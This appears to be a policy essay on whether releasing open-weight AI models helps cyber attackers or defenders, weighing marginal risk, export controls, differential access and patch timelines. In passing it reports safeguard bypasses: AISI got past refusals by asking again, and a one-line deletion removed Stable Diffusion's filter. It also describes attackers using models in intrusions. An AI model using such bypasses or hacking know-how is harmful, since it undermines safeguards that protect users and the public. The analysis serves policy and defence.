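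The researchers judged the marginal risk from AI that searches for software flaws to be low. Attackers had long had fuzzers and Metasploit, and the researchers knew of no criminals who had successfully automated the search with an open model. Defenders could use the same models, and they can see inside their own systems, which helps them spot attacks. Keeping a model closed doesn't fully solve the problem, because both attackers and defenders routinely search for flaws, and a company that watches its users may not be able to tell a security tester from a criminal.

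Open weights also let outsiders test a model without its maker's permission. Some research needs a version without safety filters, and nobody can repeat an experiment on a closed model that its company has retired. Kapoor and colleagues also worry about many products depending on the same few models, because one fault can affect them all.

Users of closed models can lose access to them, as happened with two models in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Nineteen days later, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta,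 2026) reported that the department was lifting the controls. The shutdown would not have affected a defender using a downloaded model.

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's NTIA, drew on 332 public comments. It found too little evidence to show either that the government should restrict open weights or that it never should. NTIA advised the government to keep collecting evidence and to track how long open models take to match closed ones. It acknowledged that evidence of danger might appear only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model.

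CAISI, a testing center in the same department, now does this kind of tracking. CAISI (2026) put GLM-5.2 about four months behind closed models in hacking and six months behind in overall ability. The hacking figure is close to AISI's estimate.

Kapoor's side has since focused on what the alternative would require. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute and in the newsletter Kapoor writes with Arvind Narayanan, accepts that people will misuse AI. But it points out that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, whereas model weights are files that anyone who has them can copy.

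In their low estimate of marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance. Two years later, attackers used DeepSeek's models in the ARTEX intrusions and the PaperCut campaign, though perhaps through a hosted service rather than downloaded weights. Glasswing's partners got better access, but most other defenders didn't. The estimate was reasonable for early 2024, but it can't be applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro without a new analysis.

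### Who restricted release leaves out

R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that small organizations tend to lose when a company or regulator decides who gets a model. IAPS, a policy institute, supports giving defenders privileged access, but its *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* says federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appear less involved in the Anthropic and OpenAI programs than large technology firms are. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo of AISLE, which sells AI security tools, says limits on access can widen the gap between well-resourced organizations and everyone else.

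The benefit of open weights to the smallest organizations is less clear. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that at least one in five incidents hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Only about a quarter of those attacks exploited a software vulnerability. Many of these companies also lack the staff to run a model and act on its results. The experts Axios interviewed recommended basics such as installing updates.

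The defenders who lose most from restricted release are probably those who write or test software for a living but have not been invited to use the model, such as open-source maintainers, smaller software makers and independent researchers. They have the skills to use it, and a flaw they find and fix can protect many other people.

### The case against open weights

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) responded to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI initially held back for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Both sides borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", while researchers who published similar models said that attackers would build their own anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

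Shevlane and Dafoe warned that the reasons disclosure works well for software flaws may not apply to AI. A software maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Many misuses of AI have no such remedy. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which no update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

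Hacking models attack software, which can at least be patched, so the argument about social habits mostly doesn't apply to them. But patching works less well than Shevlane and Dafoe assumed, as the repair curves and the aftermath of Heartbleed showed.

Publishing a model's weights also differs from reporting a flaw because it doesn't tell software makers what to repair. They have nothing to patch until people have used the model to search for flaws. Mimikatz, which took Microsoft years to counter, is a closer comparison than a vulnerability report.

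Seger and colleagues (2023) add in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that repairs to an open model may never reach its users. A security patch helps whoever installs it, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, which gives users who want that ability a reason to keep the old version. Users can also remove safeguards. Deleting one line of code removed the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

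The safeguards on recent open models offered little resistance in 2026 tests. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits, and AISI got around DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

Seger and colleagues stress that nobody can recall published weights. Nobody could recall Metasploit or Mimikatz either, and withdrawing ARTEX after 74 days achieved little. Open release gives up more control with a model than with these tools, because the maker of a closed model can ban a user or tighten a filter after seeing misuse. This helps only if the maker recognizes the misuse, which Kapoor and colleagues doubt.

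The two sides also disagree about whether "somebody else will publish it soon" justifies a release. In a marginal-risk analysis, a release counts as nearly harmless if attackers already have an equivalent. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to set aside what others may publish and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Now that Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are public, another open model of the same strength adds little marginal risk. But if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious one determines what everybody can download.

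### Using the delay

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposed a middle position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), which argues for making the most of "adaptation buffers". According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a buffer is the time society has to adapt between the first demonstration of a capability, usually at high cost, and its spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a related argument for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, alongside efforts to limit its spread.

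AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, and describes that lag as time for defenders to prepare. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which defends open models, calls a delay of 6 to 18 months a good balance. The lag AISI measured was already at or below the low end of that range.

What the delay achieves depends on repairs. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw on the first day of a 210-day buffer, the maker releases a patch on day 90, and organizations install it with a half-life of 159 days, the average across all flaws in Empirical Security's data. The repair formula used earlier then gives the share of machines still open when an equally capable open model arrives:

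| Situation | Machines still open at the end of the buffer |
|---|---|
| As described | 59% |
| Buffer twice as long | 24% |
| Patch on day 30 | 46% |
| Half-life of 30 days | 6% |
| No patch | 100% |

The 6% estimate is optimistic, because real repairs slow down after the easy machines are fixed. A longer buffer helps a lot, but only if somebody writes the patch. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by November had no known patch.

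Differential access tries to favor defenders during the delay. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes promoting wide access to lower-risk capabilities and managing access to medium-risk ones. For high-risk capabilities, IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* supports stricter limits. In 2026 the same researchers wrote in Lawfare that neither Anthropic's program nor OpenAI's had a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organizations that need it most. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* reports that Anthropic did commit up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations as part of Glasswing. The credits help people find flaws, but the table suggests that the shortage is in fixing them.

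Current proposals mostly concern who gets access. An article in War on the Rocks proposes giving qualified defenders at federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors logged access to full-strength tools, with emergency access during a major incident. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* puts more emphasis on repairs, recommending that experts use frontier models to find flaws and write patches, and that they publish patches that work for everyone.

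The White House has wavered over open models. In early August, its plan for voluntary reviews of advanced models exempted them, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Eight days later, it was reportedly preparing to include powerful ones, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). The software industry is lobbying to keep open models available, according to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. A voluntary American review of GLM-5.2 or the Kimi models would depend on the cooperation of the Chinese companies that made them.

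Some people think the delay is already over. Uren (2026) argued this in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, but that was too early. Kimi K3, released in July, gained full control of its target in none of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading models averaged 20. But by November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 at breaking into test networks.

### Same access, same speed, same gain

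Open release gives attackers and defenders the same file at the same time, but it does not ensure that both can run it and act on its output. Anyone could download Metasploit or ZMap on the day of release, and the same is true of open weights. Restrictions delayed some attackers, but cracked copies got around Cobalt Strike's vetting, and a leak ended the NSA's exclusive use of EternalBlue.

The evidence on speed comes from dated traces of use, such as honeypot records, detection rules and data on how quickly systems were repaired. Attackers tried new Metasploit modules within about a day and were scanning for new flaws within two days. Security companies were sometimes just as fast, and software makers could be faster when they had advance warning. The organizations that run the software took weeks or years to install fixes.

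In this part of the record, attackers move faster than the organizations they attack, and the same is probably true with AI. Most of these organizations' delay comes from testing, approvals, staff shortages and forgotten machines, which a new model doesn't remove by itself. AI may even widen the gap, because agents reduce the need for the kind of skill that Metasploit's BlueKeep module still required.

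Equal benefit is the hardest part to test because it requires knowing how many break-ins a tool caused and how many it prevented. No study has measured both for any of these tools. The Heartbleed email study came closest to a controlled test on the defensive side, but it measured repairs rather than prevented break-ins. Kenna Security's comparison linked public exploit code to more attacks but did not show that the code caused the increase.

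The older tools also favored different sides. Fuzzers seem to have helped defenders of well-maintained open-source software, while attackers got years of use out of Mimikatz before Windows blocked much of it by default. Nothing in this record suggests that gains and losses cancel out, but it also doesn't show which side an open model would favor overall.

An overall figure could also hide differences in who benefits. *The Dual-Use Gap* raises the question of who receives the defensive benefits of AI, since small organizations, local governments and volunteer maintainers may lack the tools or the people to respond. Firefox users got hundreds of fixes from Mythos Preview, but users of an abandoned program would get none while still facing attackers with better tools.

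### Where the comparison with older tools breaks down

AFL finds memory errors and Mimikatz steals passwords, but neither does both. A capable model can help with both tasks, so its developer can't publish only the part that favors defenders. Moonshot tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, for example, but much of it remained. Combining these abilities in one model mostly helps attackers, who need several skills in one intrusion.

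AI also weakens an advantage that published tools gave defenders, who could easily recognize the tools' fixed code and default settings. A model can write different code for each attack. Seger and colleagues cite some evidence that AI-generated malware evades detection systems designed for less variable programs. Attackers haven't fully escaped detection, though, since ARTEX produces plenty of suspicious traffic.

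Metasploit runs on a laptop, but the largest AI models need far more computing power. In April, Interconnects guessed that running a model of Mythos Preview's size would take about 100 high-end chips and cost around $10,000 a day. That would keep out amateurs and volunteer maintainers, but not governments, banks or successful ransomware gangs.

Smaller models are much cheaper. In AISI's tests, a full-length attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek did not get as far. The software around a model can make up for some of the difference in capability. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports AISLE's claim that open models in its system matched or exceeded Mythos's findings in some open-source code.

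The high cost of running open models gives defenders some advantage while it lasts, because it pushes users toward hosting companies, which can watch for abuse in a way that nobody can on a private machine. But costs fall, attackers steal access keys, and an attacker may need to find only one flaw, while a defender has to pay to check everything.

AI models can help fix software as well as attack it. A fuzzer only reports crashes, but a model can also propose repairs, as an AI agent did for many OSS-Fuzz bugs. This helps software makers most, especially before a release, when no user has to install the fix.

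After an open model is released, attackers have fewer steps to complete than defenders, because an exploit only has to work, while a fix also has to pass review and reach every vulnerable machine. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) divides the defenders' work into detection, verification, coordination and the spread of patches. AI models have sped up detection far more than the other steps, and human review was the slowest step for the vulnerabilities Anthropic found.

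A company can give a model its own source code, which outsiders usually don't have. This may partly explain why the Glasswing firms' own teams found so many more flaws. The need to keep code private is also an argument for open weights, because a bank or hospital may refuse to send sensitive code and records to an AI company. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, makes this argument and recommends agents that run inside the organization and need human approval for certain steps.

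The advantage is shrinking because, as Hugging Face also notes, AI is getting better at reconstructing how a program works from the finished version that customers receive. It also belongs mainly to organizations that write software. A hospital that buys its patient-record system can't search or repair the source code, so it still has to wait for the maker's patch and install it.
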